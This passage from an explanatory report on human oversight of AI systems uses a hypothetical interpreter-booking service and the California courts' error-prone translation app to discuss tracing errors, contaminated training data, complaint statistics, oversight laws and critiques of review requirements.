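| Interpreter sent to the accounts office | Requests from the same clinic with two addresses |
| Warning about a dangerous person ignored | All bookings with a note |

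The search works only if the service has kept the request, the interpreter's profile as it was that day, the version of the AI system and the name of anyone who approved the booking. If staff later corrected the profile and saved over the old one, nobody could tell which bookings had relied on it.

Suppose the search finds 60 bookings. Five are for today or tomorrow, 20 are for later, and 35 are for appointments that have already taken place. Staff should start with the five. The 35 are easy to forget because it is too late to send another interpreter, but some of those patients may have agreed to treatment they didn't understand. The hospital needs to know who they are so that a doctor can speak to them again.

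Next, someone has to fix the cause. Adding "Mandarin only" to one man's profile would leave every other profile that says "Chinese" unchanged. The service should change the rule to read the certificates, run last month's requests through both the old and new rules, and have a person read the bookings that differ. It can also use the error as a seed to test reviewers.

Finally, the service should apologize to the people affected and tell them what went wrong and what they can do about it. It should check each client's language before contacting them.

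### Accepted errors in the training data

An error that nobody traces can make later errors harder to find. If a reviewer approves a Mandarin booking for a Cantonese speaker and the software saves Mandarin as the client's language, comparing the next booking with the last one won't reveal the same mistake.

The same thing happens when the service trains a new model on its past bookings. Suppose 12 Cantonese requests a week go to interpreters who speak only Mandarin, and reviewers stop four of them. After a year, the training data contain 208 examples of this match labeled as an error and 416 labeled as correct. A model that learns from the majority will learn the wrong rule, possibly with high confidence.

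Correcting the bookings afterwards doesn't correct a model already trained on them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws that spread into a trained model may be impossible to detect and are expensive to fix, because developers have to retrain it. The service should record which bookings went into each model, and remove or correct the bad ones before the next training run. It should also record whether anyone confirmed that the client and interpreter understood each other, because that is much stronger evidence of a correct booking than a lack of objections.

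### The California courts' translator

Legal-aid groups have described many uncorrected errors in a translation app that California's courts used at public counters. The app turned speech or typing into text and translated it. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, reports in its *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025) that the app launched in July 2021, covered more than 130 languages and dialects, and was available to 28 courts.

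In August 2026, 35 organisations led by California Rural Legal Assistance and two other non-profits reported what they had found in the app's records. They had begun requesting records from the Council and 13 county courts in December 2023. Their letter, *Language Access in California Courts* (California Rural Legal Assistance, 2026), dates the app's launch to about 2020 and counts at least 32 courts.

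In one exchange, a clerk seems to have been explaining a form for asking a judge to reduce a $700 traffic fine. The app transcribed the clerk's words as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that literally into Spanish. The result was useless, but the driver could tell that something was wrong.

Other errors gave no sign that the translation was wrong. A Punjabi speaker said they did not have much money, but the clerk received "I have so much money". A plea of "no contest" became "no competition" in Spanish. Someone seeking a restraining order said they were afraid of what a person might do to them, but the clerk read "if you do something to me".

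Another driver had a drunk-driving (DUI) case and typed "DUI" as "diguay", which is how the letters sound to a Spanish speaker. The app left the word untranslated, and the clerk offered more time to produce a driving licence, apparently without realising that the driver couldn't get one for at least three months.

These errors are well documented because the letter compares several of the app's translations with those of qualified human translators. But the advocates chose the examples, so the letter can't show how often the app was wrong. For spoken exchanges, the translators also seem to have worked from the app's own transcripts and had to guess what it had misheard. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), a press release, adds that such errors cause people to miss court dates and filing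 deadlines. That is plausible, but the exchanges in the letter don't show anyone missing a date, only confusion and probably wrong advice.

The Council's papers describe the app more favourably, though they predate the letter and don't address its examples. In June 2025, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that advises courts, told a Council committee that the app was for short, simple exchanges when no other language help was reasonably available. Staff from five courts agreed that it worked well for such exchanges and valued being able to help people when no bilingual colleague was there. The Judicial Council of California had also used scripts to test the accuracy of vendors' products. But a script contains what its author expects people to say, so the scripts probably didn't include "diguay" or a voice from the next counter.

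The instruction to keep to simple exchanges was hard to follow because a clerk who doesn't speak the language can't tell whether a question is simple until she understands it. She could stop the conversation but didn't know enough to see why she should. An expert reviewed all the Spanish exchanges, but the stated purpose was to improve the app, and the person had presumably left the counter by then. The advocates say nobody reviewed the exchanges in other languages.

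With the transcripts, the courts could have traced some errors. The app also translated DUI as "IUD", a contraceptive device, so searching the records from traffic counters for "IUD" would have found more drivers the app had misunderstood. Contacting them would have been harder unless the transcripts included names or case numbers. Recording those details lets a court reach people to correct errors, but it also creates a file of private conversations that the court has to protect.

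The Judicial Council of California completed six training modules and a tip sheet for staff in 2025, according to its *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2025). A California Courts notice states that the service ended on 24 April 2026 but gives no reason.

The advocates want a qualified person to review any machine translation before it reaches a member of the public. This is practical for letters and forms. In a live conversation, anyone qualified to check every sentence could interpret instead, so the demand would in effect replace the app with interpreters. Whether that is better depends on what happens when no interpreter is available. The letter describes courts that turned people away or told them to bring a friend, but also says court staff often fail to use the telephone interpreters they have. The case for an unchecked app is weak if a telephone interpreter can join within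 minutes.

### Complaints as a separate check

The California courts received very few complaints while the app was in use. The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) reports a survey of 54 courts for the 2024–25 financial year, which found fewer than ten complaints statewide about language services of any kind, including court interpreters. California has 6.4 million residents with limited English, according to the Council.

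Few complaints can mean few errors, but a complaint arrives only after several other things have happened:

**complaints = errors × share noticed × share of those people who know where to complain × share of those who do × share that staff record**

A low number of recorded complaints is weak evidence that errors are either rare or common. For example, if people notice 20% of the errors that affect them, 20% of those people know where to complain, 10% of those do so, and staff record half of the complaints, then only one error in 500 leads to a recorded complaint. Ten recorded complaints would then correspond to 5,000 errors. These percentages are invented, and others would give a very different total.

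Complaints are more useful for discovering kinds of error that reviewers can't see. A client knows which language she speaks, so one complaint from her can reveal a wrong entry that looks correct on every screen in the office. After each complaint, the service should search for other errors with the same cause.

Interpreters and staff notice errors too. An interpreter usually discovers within a minute that he and the client don't share a language, and he can report it in English. The booking service could ask every interpreter after each appointment whether he and the client understood each other. California Rural Legal Assistance says staff had reported that the app misheard people, mistranslated legal terms and picked up nearby voices. A manager who counted only formal complaints would have missed those warnings. The NCSC advises courts to evaluate regularly whether each use of machine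 translation is still appropriate, and staff reports would be a good place to start.

### What the law requires

Several laws give people a right to human review or set rules for how organisations provide it. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, education and migration. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much those people must understand.

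Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If an organisation has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use of the system and inform the provider. For many decisions about individuals, it must also tell the person that a high-risk system is involved. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices.

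Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" without considering the case.

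Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. A reviewer who has 50 seconds, can't open the source record and never overrides the system would be hard to describe as meaningfully involved.

From July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each case individually before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law covers only denials, so a wrong approval can go through without this review.

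California Rural Legal Assistance quotes a US federal rule on health programmes that requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the original is complex or technical. California's court rules require judges and staff to verify material from generative AI and correct its errors. The organisation argues that the courts should apply the same protection to translation software.

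None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. An organisation could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority, give her 800 cases a day, and still call this human oversight.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of public policy and technology, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the rules can make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output.

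Imperfect review still stops some errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught between 31% and 82% of the wrong figures, depending on the kind of error. But Green's objection holds if the promise of review persuades an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose an agency that makes 50 errors a month by hand buys a system that makes 200, expecting reviewers to catch 90% of them. If they catch only 50%, the agency is left with 100 errors a month.

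Another reply is that weak oversight is acceptable if a system makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito objects that when errors are serious, the total number of failures matters, and this can rise if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls. That objection is weaker if the extra work helps people who would otherwise have received no help.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before adopting the system. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewer. Under his proposal, the booking service would plant known errors and measure how many its reviewers catch before relying on them.

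In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame, although they had little control over it. At the booking service, this could be the reviewer who spent 50 seconds on a form that was already wrong and approved the wrong interpreter.

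Removing all responsibility from reviewers could also do harm. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A fair rule would hold each person responsible for what they could control. A reviewer who had the original request open and ignored a warning in it should be held responsible for that. If the evidence wasn't available to her, or the queue left no time to read it, the manager who set up the review should be responsible instead. To tell these cases apart, the service should record how long the reviewer had, which documents she could open and whether she had asked to stop the batch.
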